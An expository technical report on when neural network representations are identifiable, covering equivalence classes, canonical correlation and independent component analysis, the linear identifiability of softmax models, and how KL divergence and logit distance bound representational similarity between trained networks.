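# Identifiability of shared representations across neural networks and data modalities

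## What it means to recover a shared representation uniquely

A neural network turns each input into a vector of numbers at every layer, and each vector is that layer's representation of the input. Two networks that start from different random weights and train on the same data end up with different vectors, but one network's vectors are often close to a simple transformation of the other's. Models of quite different data, such as images and text, also seem to move towards a common way of arranging the things they describe. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, call this stability surprising and ask what exactly is stable.

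A quantity is identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions determine it uniquely, up to a stated class of harmless changes. This matters in practice because a researcher who finds a "sentiment direction" in one network and wants to look for it in another needs to know whether training had to produce that direction or it is an accident of one run.

### Photographs and captions

In a collection of captioned photographs, the object in a scene influences both the photograph and its caption. The object is therefore a shared factor, a hidden variable that underlies two or more datasets, modalities or networks. Lighting influences only the photograph and the choice of phrasing influences only the caption, so these are private factors. The data are paired because we know which caption goes with which photograph.

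Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, built an artificial dataset of this kind, in which they knew every factor because they had chosen it. The object's shape and its position appear in both image and text. The object's rotation, the position of the spotlight and the background colour appear only in the image, while the text varies among five types of phrase. Leaving out cases in between, one can write

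$$x_1 = f_1(c, m_1), \qquad x_2 = f_2(c, m_2),$$

where $x_1$ is the photograph, $x_2$ the caption, $c$ the shared factors, and $m_1$ and $m_2$ the private ones. The functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ are unknown, and so are all their arguments.

A feature can also be partly shared. In the same dataset, the image shows the object's exact hue, and the caption gives the nearest colour name from a palette that the program picks at random. A definition has to settle whether colour counts as common or private, because infinitely many divisions into common and private parts fit the same measurements, as Karakasis and Saad (2026) point out in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*.

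### Equivalence classes, from loose to strict

In classical statistics, a parameter is identifiable if different values of it always give different distributions of the data. A neural network's weights are not identifiable in this sense, because swapping two neurons along with their connections changes the weights but not the network's behaviour. Identifiability theory therefore studies representations instead, and requires uniqueness only up to an equivalence class, which is a set of representations that cannot be distinguished using the data. Researchers can only claim what is true of every representation in the class. For example, Celsius and Fahrenheit are equally good temperature scales, so "twice as warm" is not meaningful because it depends on the scale, but "this gap is twice that gap" holds on both.

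Four classes come up often. Suppose the true factors are an object's horizontal position $z_1$ and its height $z_2$, with photograph A at (1, 0) and photograph B at (0, 1), so the two are 1.41 apart. The table gives one member of each class.

| Class | Example of what the network stores | A | B | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invertible nonlinear | $(z_1,\ z_2 + z_1^2)$ | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
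| Invertible linear | $(z_1 + z_2,\ z_2)$ | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Rotation | both axes turned by 45° | (0.71, 0.71) | (−0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 |
| Signed permutation | $(-z_2,\ z_1)$ | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 1.41 |

If the class contains every invertible nonlinear function, the researcher can say that the representation contains the information about position and height and that some decoder could extract it, but distances and directions carry no meaning. Daunhawer and colleagues use this class to define recovery of a group of factors. An encoder block-identifies the shared factors $c$ if its output $\hat c$ equals $h(c)$ for some invertible function $h$. The output then contains all the information in the shared factors and none from the private factors, but it may mix the shared factors together. Factors are component-identified if each is recovered separately, up to order and a rescaling or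 one-variable transformation. With more than two modalities, the two cases can occur together. In *Causal Representation Learning from Multimodal Biomedical Observations* (2024), a set of factors is identifiable either by itself or only as part of a larger block that also contains more widely shared factors.

Much more is preserved under invertible linear maps. A linear probe, a weighted sum of activations fitted to predict a concept, works equally well on every member of the class once its weights are refitted. In the table's second row, subtracting the second coordinate from the first returns $z_1$ exactly. It is therefore safe to claim that "the network encodes position linearly", and *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) uses a result of this type to justify a choice of probes. Claims based on cosine similarities between concept directions or on lists of nearest neighbours are not safe.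 Steering, in which a researcher changes one coordinate to alter the network's behaviour, is also unsafe because the coordinate that correlates best with a concept may be a mixture of several, as *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) explains.

Rotations (here including reflections) preserve all distances and angles, so claims about neighbours and clusters become legitimate. If the class also allows a change of overall scale, as in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026), only ratios of distances are preserved. Individual coordinates still have no meaning, because although a released model's weights fix one set of axes, another model's weights may fix a different set. Comparing coordinates between models therefore requires explicitly aligning them first.

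A single coordinate has a meaning only in the last class. If one coordinate tracks height, then some coordinate tracks height in every retrained network, though its index may differ and it may increase downwards instead of upwards. Nelson and colleagues consider this remaining ambiguity generally unresolvable, because the data do not determine whether a horizontal position should be measured from the left or from the right. Many theorems also leave the scale of each coordinate undetermined, but requiring unit variance fixes it.

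Changing a coordinate that tracks just one concept may still affect other concepts. Mueller and colleagues generated 382,459 sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and domain, and trained sparse autoencoders (models that rewrite activations as a combination of a few learned features) on the activations of two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Most features responded to a single concept, but the concepts were spread over many features, and a probe generally needed about ten of them before its accuracy levelled off. Steering the best feature for one concept often changed other concepts too. So even a clean correlation between a feature and a concept is weak evidence about what an intervention will do.

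### Repeatable is weaker than correct

Nelson and colleagues split identifiability into two properties that earlier work had tended to run together. Write $f_\theta$ for the representation that a network with weights $\theta$ computes, and $\mathcal{H}$ for a class of transformations such as rotations. The representation is statistically identifiable up to $\mathcal{H}$ if, for any two sets of weights $\theta$ and $\theta'$ that both minimise the expected training loss,

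$$f_\theta = h \circ f_{\theta'} \quad \text{for some } h \in \mathcal{H}.$$

Retraining gives the same thing again. The representation is structurally identifiable if every such minimiser satisfies $h \circ f_\theta = u$ for some $h \in \mathcal{H}$, where $u$ stands for the factors that actually generated the data. (The full definitions allow an error $\epsilon$ in both equations, which matters for networks that only nearly agree.)

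Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability. If two networks each match $u$ after a transformation from $\mathcal{H}$, then applying the second network's transformation, followed by the inverse of the first's, maps the second network onto the first.

The converse fails, as Nelson and colleagues show with a linear regression on data that do not follow a line. For example, let $x$ be uniform between 0 and 1 and let $y = x^2$ plus noise. The least-squares slope is the covariance of $x$ and $x^2$ divided by the variance of $x$, which is $(1/12)/(1/12) = 1$, and the intercept is $1/3 - 1/2 = -1/6$. With enough data, every analyst arrives at $y = x - 1/6$, the straight line that best fits the true curve, but at $x = 0$ it is off by a sixth. A network could likewise mix the lighting into its representation of the object in every training run, and repeating the training would not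 reveal the error. Agreement between networks is therefore evidence for the first property, but establishing the second requires an assumption about how the world produced the data, or an experiment in which the researcher knows the factors.

Fields use these terms differently. Nelson and colleagues trace the structural sense to econometrics around 1950 and the statistical sense to textbook inference. *Interpretability of Epidemiological Models* (2021), however, uses "statistical identifiability" for a property that also depends on the estimation procedure and that implies structural identifiability, whereas in this report the implication runs the other way.

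### Canonical correlation and independent components

Much of the later work builds on two linear methods. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which the statistician Harold Hotelling introduced in 1936, takes paired samples from two sources and looks for one direction in each, $q_1$ and $q_2$, such that the projections correlate as strongly as possible:

$$\sigma_1 = \max_{q_1, q_2} \frac{q_1^\top \Sigma_{12}\, q_2}{\sqrt{q_1^\top \Sigma_{11}\, q_1}\ \sqrt{q_2^\top \Sigma_{22}\, q_2}}$$

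Here $\Sigma_{11}$ and $\Sigma_{22}$ are the covariance matrices within each source and $\Sigma_{12}$ is the covariance between them. Repeating the search among projections uncorrelated with the earlier ones gives $\sigma_2$, $\sigma_3$ and so on, up to the smaller of the two dimensions, $s$. The mean canonical correlation is their average, $(\sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_s)/s$. For example, correlations of 1, 0.8 and 0.3 give 0.7. Karakasis and Saad show that an invertible linear map on either side leaves every $\sigma_i$ unchanged, so the average suits the linear equivalence class. But very different sets of correlations can have the same average. Correlations of 1 and 0 have the same mean as 0.5 and 0.5, but only the first set includes a perfectly correlated pair of projections. Where several canonical correlations are equal, CCA fixes the subspace but not the axes inside it, so it may recover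 shared factors only as a block, if it recovers them at all.

Independent component analysis (ICA) goes after the axes. It assumes that the observed vector is a linear mixture of statistically independent sources,

$$X = AZ + \mu,$$

with the mixing matrix $A$, the sources $Z$ and the offset $\mu$ all unknown. Some ambiguity comes with the model, as Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, spells out: one can reorder the sources, shift them, or stretch a source and shrink the matching column of $A$, and $X$ stays the same. For an invertible $A$ these are the only ambiguities as long as at most one source is Gaussian, a classical result that *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) states as an equivalence relation. Most algorithms begin by whitening the data, that is, by transforming them linearly until the coordinates are uncorrelated and have unit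 variance. After that, *Independent vector analysis* (2025) explains, only an orthogonal matrix remains to be found. In terms of the four classes, whitening goes from linear maps to rotations, and ICA from rotations to signed permutations.

### Why Gaussian sources defeat ICA

Let $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ be independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density depends only on $z_1^2 + z_2^2$, so the cloud of points is round, and a round cloud looks the same after any rotation. Now suppose a network stores the mixture

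$$x_1 = 2 z_1, \qquad x_2 = z_1 + z_2.$$

The observed cloud is a tilted ellipse with variances 4 and 2 and covariance 2. Turn the sources by 45°, setting $s_1 = (z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $s_2 = (z_2 - z_1)/\sqrt{2}$. The new sources are again independent Gaussians of unit variance, and the very same data now read

$$x_1 = \sqrt{2}\,(s_1 - s_2), \qquad x_2 = \sqrt{2}\, s_1.$$

In the first account, $x_1$ depends on a single source and $x_2$ on both, while in the second, $x_2$ depends on a single source and $x_1$ on both. The two accounts give the same mean and covariance, which determine a Gaussian distribution, so more data will not distinguish them. Whitening turns the ellipse back into a round cloud, which every rotation fits equally well. Factor analysts encountered this problem decades ago and called it factor rotation, as *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*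 (2023) recounts.

With uniform sources the cloud is a square, and a square has corners. Rotate it by 45° and the coordinates stop being independent, because a point at the far right tip of the diamond must have height zero. ICA can detect this through the excess kurtosis, the fourth moment of a standardised variable minus 3, which is 0 for a Gaussian and −1.2 for a uniform variable. For a projection of independent unit-variance sources with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, where $w_1^2 + w_2^2 = 1$, Forré derives

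$$\mathrm{kurt}(w_1 Z_1 + w_2 Z_2) = w_1^4\, \mathrm{kurt}(Z_1) + w_2^4\, \mathrm{kurt}(Z_2).$$

For the uniform cloud, the formula gives an excess kurtosis of −1.2 along a true axis. Along the diagonal, each weight to the fourth power is 1/4, so the result is −0.6. The true axes are therefore the least Gaussian directions. For the Gaussian cloud, the formula gives 0 in every direction. The formula also explains why both axes can still be recovered in two dimensions when one source is Gaussian. The non-Gaussian source determines its own axis, and the Gaussian source's axis must be perpendicular to it.

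A source can have zero excess kurtosis without being Gaussian. One example is a variable that takes the values −1, 0 and 1 with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Such sources are identifiable in principle, but an algorithm that relies on kurtosis alone would fail to recover them.

On real networks, ICA removes part of the ambiguity. Nelson and colleagues fitted transformations between pairs of networks from separate training runs and measured the average remaining error as a share of the diameter of the representation space. For two runs of the language model Pythia-160M, the error was 0.219 with the best permutation, 0.150 with the best rigid map (a rotation, with rescaling allowed) and 0.131 with the best linear map. ICA, which does not use information about which activations correspond, had an error of 0.202, closing 25% of the gap between the permutation and the rigid map. It closed 40%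 of the gap for two runs of the image classifier ResNet-18 and up to nearly 60% for masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of an image. Gaussian sources, dependent sources or imperfect training could explain the remaining gap, but these causes cannot be separated using the error figures alone.

### The order of the work

The equivalence class has to come first because it determines which comparisons make sense. The theory of what training determines comes next. It covers what two networks must have in common if their predictions are identical, and how much of that still holds when the predictions are only close or the layer is earlier. A researcher can then choose a similarity measure to match, check the score against chance, and fit an explicit map between the networks to see whether one can use the other's activations. Separating shared from private factors is a further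 step, which is easiest with paired data and linear methods, harder with nonlinear encoders, and hardest without pairs. Sparse features come last because it helps to know whether they recur within one network before learning a common set for several.

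## What identical predictions imply about two networks' final representations

Two networks can assign exactly the same probability to every label for every input and still differ in their weights and in their activations at every layer. But in a large family of models, if there are enough labels, the vectors from which two such networks compute their predictions can differ only by an invertible linear map. This is a reason to expect separately trained networks to have something in common, and it also rules out some popular comparisons between them.

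### Models whose logits are dot products

In this family, a network $f$ turns the input $x$ into a vector of $M$ numbers, and a second function $g$ assigns a vector of the same length to every possible label $y$. The dot product of the two is the label's logit, or raw score, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)}$$

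Work on language models calls $f(x)$ the embedding and $g(y)$ the unembedding.

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) lists the members of this model family. In an image classifier, $f$ is everything up to the layer before the logits, and $g(y)$ is the set of final-layer weights for class $y$. In GPT-2 and GPT-3, $x$ is the text so far, $y$ is the next token (a word or part of one), and $g$ is a look-up table. BERT, which fills in blanked-out words, has the same form. So does contrastive predictive coding, which trains a network to distinguish the patch that belongs to an image from distractors, and where $g$ can also be a neural network. Models that contrast images with captions also score pairs by dot products, though factors private to images or to captions complicate their theory.

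A model that adds a bias to each logit still belongs to the family, because one can append a constant 1 to $f(x)$ and the bias to $g(y)$. Language models normalise their last activation vector before they compute logits. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes the LayerNorm method, which subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their scale, and then multiplies and shifts each coordinate by learned amounts. The embedding $f(x)$ is the vector after this step. Doubling the vector before normalisation leaves the predictions essentially unchanged, so a researcher who records activations at that point compares lengths that the predictions do not determine.

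### The theorem and its proof

Adding the same vector to every $g(y)$ shifts all the logits for an input by the same amount, which doesn't change the softmax output. Only differences between unembeddings affect the predictions, so the theorem's main assumption, the diversity condition, is about those differences. A model satisfies it if there are $M$ pairs of labels whose difference vectors $g(a) - g(b)$ are linearly independent.

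Suppose two models have embeddings of the same length $M$, and the same $M$ pairs of labels satisfy the condition in both. Roeder and colleagues prove that if the models give identical probabilities, then there is an invertible matrix $A$ such that $f'(x) = A f(x)$ for every input $x$.

The proof takes only a few lines. For any two labels $a$ and $b$, the normalising sum cancels from the ratio of their probabilities:

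$$\log \frac{p(a \mid x)}{p(b \mid x)} = \big(g(a) - g(b)\big)\cdot f(x).$$

The left-hand side is the same for both models, so the right-hand sides must be equal too. Write this equation down for all $M$ pairs, and collect the difference vectors as the columns of a matrix $L$ for the first model and $L'$ for the second. Then

$$L'^\top f'(x) = L^\top f(x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad f'(x) = (L'^\top)^{-1} L^\top f(x) = A f(x).$$

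The diversity condition makes $L$ and $L'$ invertible, so $A$ is invertible too. Because neither $L$ nor $L'$ depends on $x$, the same $A$ works for all inputs. The proof doesn't use the internal structure of $f$, so the result would apply to a transformer and a recurrent network as well as to two networks with the same architecture.

If the embeddings also span all $M$ dimensions, the unembedding differences change by the inverse transpose, $(A^{-1})^\top$. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) states the theorem as an equivalence. Under the diversity condition, two models make the same predictions if and only if such a matrix relates their representations. So predictions alone can identify the representations only up to an invertible linear map.

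This result establishes statistical identifiability, not structural identifiability, because it doesn't show that the networks recover the true factors behind the data. Roeder and colleagues cite an earlier theorem by Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner that does show recovery, up to a linear map and a shift, but it assumes that an invertible function generated the data from those factors.

The diversity condition requires $M$ independent differences, which takes at least $M + 1$ labels. Language models have more than enough. Pythia-1B's unembedding matrix, for example, has 50,304 rows for about 2,000 dimensions. A classifier with ten classes and a 512-dimensional final layer fails the condition because ten vectors have at most nine independent differences. When there are enough labels, Roeder and colleagues argue that the differences have zero probability of being exactly dependent if the weights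 are randomly initialised. That seems right, but it doesn't show how close to dependent the differences become during training.

### The same predictions with different angles

Let $M = 2$, with three labels whose unembeddings are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. An input with the embedding $(2, 1)$ gets the logits 2, 1 and −3, or probabilities of about 0.727, 0.268 and 0.005. Now build a second network by applying

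$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (B^{-1})^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

to the embeddings and the unembeddings respectively. The table includes a second input, with the embedding $(1, -2)$.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| $f(x_1)$ | (2, 1) | (4, 3) |
| $f(x_2)$ | (1, −2) | (2, −1) |
| $g(1),\ g(2),\ g(3)$ | (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, −1) | (0.5, 0), (−0.5, 1), (0, −1) |
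| Logits for $x_1$ | 2, 1, −3 | 2, 1, −3 |
| Logits for $x_2$ | 1, −2, 1 | 1, −2, 1 |
| Cosine between $f(x_1)$ and $f(x_2)$ | 0 | 0.45 |

The construction in the proof recovers $B$ from the unembeddings alone. Subtracting the third label's unembedding from the first two gives $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$ in the first network, and $(0.5, 1)$ and $(-0.5, 2)$ in the second. These differences are the columns of $L$ and $L'$, and $(L'^\top)^{-1}L^\top = B$.

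The first network places the two inputs at a right angle, while the second gives them a cosine of $5/(5\sqrt{5}) \approx 0.45$. The networks make identical predictions, so the predictions do not determine whether these inputs are "unrelated" or "fairly similar". Likewise, the cosine between the unembeddings of the first two labels is 0 in the first network and −0.45 in the second.

Cosines between embeddings often seem meaningful in practice, in which case something other than the predictions must determine them. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, worked out one case exactly, using linear recommender models that score an item for a user by the dot product of their vectors. When the training objective penalises only the size of the product of the two factor matrices, one can stretch any dimension of the user vectors and shrink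 the same dimension of the item vectors by the same factor without changing the objective. If the embeddings have as many dimensions as there are items, one such rescaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of zero. In a simulation with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, even moderate rescalings produced very different patterns of similarity between the items.

Penalising the user and item vectors separately, much as weight decay does in deep learning, removes this freedom and makes the solution unique up to rotation, which does not change cosines. In the example above, the squared lengths of all the embeddings and unembeddings add up to 14 in the first network and 32.5 in the second, so a penalty on lengths would favour the first even though the predictions are identical. Cosines may therefore agree across training runs because of the penalty or the optimiser. Steck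 and colleagues leave open whether the cosines fixed by the penalty are also the best measure of similarity in meaning.

### Too few labels, or different widths

The original theorem does not cover a ten-class classifier with a wide final layer or two language models of different widths. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) covers both cases by determining which part of an embedding affects the logits.

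In one example from Marconato and colleagues, three tokens have the unembeddings $(1, 0)$, $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. These differ only in the second coordinate, so the first coordinate of an embedding adds the same amount to every logit and doesn't affect the predictions. An embedding of $(3, 1)$ gives the logits 3, 4 and 2, and an embedding of $(10, 1)$ gives 10, 11 and 9, which the softmax turns into the same probabilities. Marconato and colleagues add a wave to the first coordinate and obtain two models with identical predictions whose embeddings are not related by any linear map. A network of width 1, with the embedding 1 and the unembeddings 0, 1 and −1, would also make the same prediction.

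In general, let $\mathcal{F}$ be the space that the embeddings span and $\mathcal{G}$ the space that the unembedding differences span, and write $P_{\mathcal{F}}$ and $P_{\mathcal{G}}$ for the orthogonal projections onto them. The logit differences depend on the embedding only through its projection onto $\mathcal{M}$, the image of $P_{\mathcal{F}}P_{\mathcal{G}}$. They depend on the unembeddings only through a corresponding space $\mathcal{N}$ of the same dimension. Marconato and colleagues call this dimension the model's effective complexity. In the example it is 1, whatever the width. They then prove that two models of any widths have the same predictions if and only if an invertible linear map connects the parts that count,

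$$P_{\mathcal{M}} f(x) = A\, P_{\tilde{\mathcal{M}}} \tilde f(x),$$

and a matching map connects the unembedding differences within $\mathcal{N}$ and $\tilde{\mathcal{N}}$. The effective complexities must then be equal, so this number belongs to the predictions and not to a particular network. With equal widths and the diversity condition, $\mathcal{M}$ is the whole space and the earlier theorem returns.

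For the ten-class classifier, predictions fix at most nine dimensions of the final layer, so a comparison that uses all 512 also includes dimensions that the theorem does not constrain. The theorem also requires both models to have the same list of labels. It therefore doesn't cover language models with different token vocabularies, although Marconato and colleagues suspect that a version restricted to the shared tokens could hold.

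### Linear properties that hold in all equivalent networks or in none

A linear probe with weights $w$ outputs $w \cdot f(x)$. In a second network with embeddings $Bf(x)$, a probe with weights $(B^{-1})^\top w$ gives the same output for every input. In the example, a probe with weights $(1, 0)$ outputs 2 and 1 for the two inputs in the first network, and a probe with weights $(0.5, 0)$ outputs the same values in the second.

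Researchers also use the term "concept direction" for a difference between embeddings, such as the average over positive sentences minus the average over negative ones. This difference is multiplied by $B$ itself when it is carried from the first network to the second. For example, the vector from $x_2$ to $x_1$ is $(1, 3)$ in the first network and $B(1, 3) = (2, 4)$ in the second. Adding this vector to an embedding raises the probe's output by 1 in both networks, but its cosine with the probe's weights rises from 0.32 to 0.45. Anyone transferring a concept direction between networks therefore needs to know which kind it is, because probe weights and steering vectors require different matrices.

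Marconato and colleagues extend this reasoning to relations between texts. Let $s$ be a sentence and $q$ a question appended to it, such as "Is the text written in English?". A network represents the question linearly if a single matrix and offset give the embedding of the combined text from that of the sentence alone:

$$f(s\,q) = A_q f(s) + a_q \quad \text{for every } s.$$

If this holds for $f$, then $f' = Bf$ satisfies

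$$f'(s\,q) = (B A_q B^{-1})\, f'(s) + B a_q,$$

which has the same form. The argument also runs backwards, so the property holds in all networks with these predictions or in none of them. The probability of "yes" against "no" can then be computed from $f(s)$ by a linear probe, and this ability is likewise shared. Without the diversity condition, the result survives as long as the property involves only the spaces $\mathcal{M}$ and $\mathcal{N}$.

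The step from "easy" to "easiest" is often parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" in the unembeddings. Marconato and colleagues show that the two steps are parallel within $\mathcal{N}$ exactly when the log-odds of one word pair are a fixed multiple of the log-odds of the other in every context. This condition depends only on predictions, so steps that are parallel within $\mathcal{N}$ in one network are parallel there in every equivalent network. Outside $\mathcal{N}$, steps may be parallel in one network but not in another. Yet researchers regularly see parallel steps when they plot the leading principal components of whole representations, where large distortions outside $\mathcal{N}$ would hide them. Real networks thus appear more regular than the theorem requires. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the chosen width may happen to satisfy the diversity condition, or that the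 architecture or training algorithm favours some equivalent networks over others.

None of this explains why linear properties arise, since the theorem also holds when none of the networks has them. Whether a given network has one is an empirical question. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B sentences along with a question about each, and trained a linear probe to reproduce the model's answer probabilities from the embedding of the sentence alone. They put the question before the sentence, in the system prompt, which departs slightly from the definition. At middle layers, the probe's F1 score for predicting the model's most likely answer (1 is perfect) was roughly 0.9 or higher for tense and truthfulness in both models. For the language of the sentence, it was 0.98 on Llama but only 0.62 on Gemma. At the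 final layer, the probe's probabilities for tense diverged from the model's by about 0.02 on Llama and 0.23 on Gemma.

A property can be strong in Llama and weak in Gemma without contradicting the theorem, because the two models make different predictions. When asked directly, Llama identified the language with an F1 score of 0.97 and Gemma with 0.59. Valer and colleagues also found that a probe's success can be misleading. When asked whether a sentence was subjective, Gemma gave nearly the same answer every time, and any probe can reproduce a constant answer by setting its weights to zero.

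### The first experiments, and the assumption they could not meet

Roeder and colleagues tested their theorem on three kinds of model. The first was a classifier with 18 classes and two-dimensional embeddings, built to meet every assumption of the theorem. The mean canonical correlation between two trained networks reached its maximum after about 4,000 training steps. The second was contrastive predictive coding on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. Similarity grew with training, more data and wider hidden layers. The third was GPT-2, and they ran about 2,000 sentences through each of its four released sizes. The last layers correlated more strongly across sizes than any of three earlier layers. This fits the theory only loosely, because the four models differ in width and do not make the same predictions.

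The theorem applies only when the two networks' predictions agree exactly. They would agree if both networks could represent the true data distribution and were trained to the optimum on unlimited data, because both would then predict that distribution. Marconato and colleagues give two reasons why language models don't meet these conditions. A network of fixed width can express only some distributions, and the softmax gives every sequence of tokens a nonzero probability, even though many never occur in real text. Nielsen and colleagues conclude that models trained independently, even on the same data, will almost never agree exactly, and whether near-agreement is enough depends on how one measures it.

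## What follows when predictions are only close, and in earlier layers

Researchers usually measure how close two models' predictions are with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single input $x$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p'(y \mid x)},$$

and one then averages over inputs. The result is 0 only if the predictions are identical. It is also tied to training. If the first model generated the labels, the second model's expected cross-entropy loss (the average of minus the log of the probability it gives the correct label) exceeds the first's by exactly the KL divergence.

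Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can have a tiny KL divergence without having embeddings that are almost linearly related. For embeddings of length $M$ and at least $M + 1$ labels, there are pairs of models whose KL divergence can be made as small as one likes while the error of the best linear map between their embeddings stays the same.

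### Moving the clusters around

In their construction, all unembeddings have the same length $\rho$ but different directions, and each input's embedding is closest in direction to the unembedding of its most likely label. The second model uses the same set of unembeddings but matches them to different labels, and each cluster of embeddings moves with its label. Then $\rho$ grows in both models.

The effect already appears with four labels in two dimensions. In this example, each input's embedding is the unit vector listed for its label, and the label's unembedding is $\rho$ times that vector.

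| Label | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| B | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| C | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| D | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

For an input of class A, the logits of A, B, C and D are $\rho, 0, -\rho, 0$ in the first network and $\rho, -\rho, 0, 0$ in the second. Both networks give A the highest logit by the same margin, and only the logits of B and C differ between them. But no linear map takes the first network's embeddings to the second's. A and C are opposite in the first network, so a linear map would have to send them to opposite vectors, but they are at a right angle in the second. If the four classes are equally common, the two canonical correlations are 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.5.

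The KL divergence is $\rho\,(p_B - p_C)$, where $p_B$ and $p_C$ are the first network's probabilities for the two disputed labels on an input of class A. By symmetry, the value is the same for the other classes.

| $\rho$ | Probability of the correct label | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.907 | 0.129 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.995 | 0.015 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 0.99999 | 0.00007 | 0.5 |

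Other arrangements make the representations even less similar. When Nielsen and colleagues simulated their construction and raised $\rho$ from 3 to 18, the KL divergence between the models' predictions fell from 0.8866 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation between their representations never rose above 0.001.

The KL divergence multiplies each log-ratio by $p(y \mid x)$, so disagreements about unlikely labels contribute little to it. Suppose one model gives a label a probability of one in a million and the other gives it one in a trillion. The log-ratio is 13.8, but it adds only 0.000014 to the KL divergence. The proof in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* uses the same weighting. As $\rho$ grows, the disagreement about an unlikely label grows in proportion to $\rho$, while the label's probability shrinks exponentially. The exact theorem for identical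 predictions, by contrast, reconstructs the embedding from $M$ log-ratios and weights improbable labels as heavily as probable ones. Much of the geometry can therefore depend on labels that hardly affect the KL divergence.

As a corollary, if every input in a dataset has a single correct label, two models can both bring their cross-entropy loss arbitrarily close to zero and still have embeddings that are far from linearly related. The problem is less extreme for text, because several next tokens are often plausible and the loss constrains their relative probabilities. But most tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000 are implausible in any given context.

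The construction does not show whether training finds such solutions. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional embeddings. In one run the "truck" cluster lay between "automobile" and "ship", and in another between "automobile" and "horse". The two runs had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 and a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. They show that equally good models can arrange their classes differently, as in the construction, but the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, which is not small. Swaps may also be more likely here than in a wide layer, because ten classes in two dimensions have to line up around a circle, where each has only two neighbours.

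In a second experiment, on artificial data with up to 18 classes, networks with 256 units per hidden layer did agree with each other more closely, in both predictions and representations, than networks with 16. The embeddings were again two-dimensional, so the extra capacity was in the layers before them.

### Comparing logits instead

If improbable labels cause the trouble, one remedy is a distance that doesn't discount them. The 2025 paper proposed one based on the variance of log-probabilities and proved that it limits how dissimilar the representations can be, but the CIFAR-10 models were too far apart for the limit to say anything. In their 2026 paper on logit distance, Nielsen and colleagues use a simpler quantity. Let $u(x)$ be the list of a model's logits for the input $x$, shifted so that they add up to zero. The squared logit distance is

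$$d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2 = \mathbb{E}_x\, \lVert u(x) - u'(x) \rVert^2,$$

the squared difference summed over all labels and averaged over inputs. The shift removes the constant that the softmax ignores.

A small logit distance does guarantee similar embeddings:

$$m_{\mathrm{CCA}}\big(f(x), f'(x)\big) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2}{M\,\mu}.$$

Here $m_{\mathrm{CCA}}$ is the mean canonical correlation, and $\mu$ is the $M$-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the first model's logits, which is the variance of the logits along the weakest of the $M$ directions in which they vary. With $M = 2$, $\mu = 4$ and a squared logit distance of 0.4, the mean canonical correlation is at least $1 - 0.4/8 = 0.95$. If one dimension of the embedding barely affects the logits, $\mu$ is close to zero and the bound becomes uninformative. This is expected, since a small change in the logits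 could then scramble that dimension completely.

In the four-label example, the squared logit distance is $2\rho^2$. As $\rho$ goes from 3 to 12, the distance rises from 4.2 to 17.0, while the KL divergence falls almost to zero. The eigenvalue $\mu$ is $\rho^2$, so the bound is $1 - 2\rho^2/2\rho^2 = 0$ for every $\rho$. The true value is 0.5, so the bound holds, but it doesn't guarantee any similarity.

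### What a small KL divergence can still guarantee

One can rule out the construction by assuming that neither model ever gives any label a probability below some $\tau$. Nielsen and colleagues prove that for $\tau < 1/3$,

$$2\, D_{\mathrm{KL}} \;\le\; d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2 \;\le\; \frac{4 \log(\tau)^2}{\tau}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}},$$

with $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ now averaged over inputs. Together with the previous bound, the right-hand inequality turns a small KL divergence into a guarantee about representations.

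The factor is enormous, however. For $\tau = 0.00001$, it is $4(\ln \tau)^2/\tau = 4 \times 132.5 / 0.00001$, or about 53 million. To guarantee a squared logit distance below 1, one would need a KL divergence below 0.00000002. This value of $\tau$ is already high for a language model, since with 50,000 tokens even a uniform distribution gives each only 0.00002. A better proof could not reduce the factor much, because its dependence on $\tau$ is the best possible apart from the logarithms.

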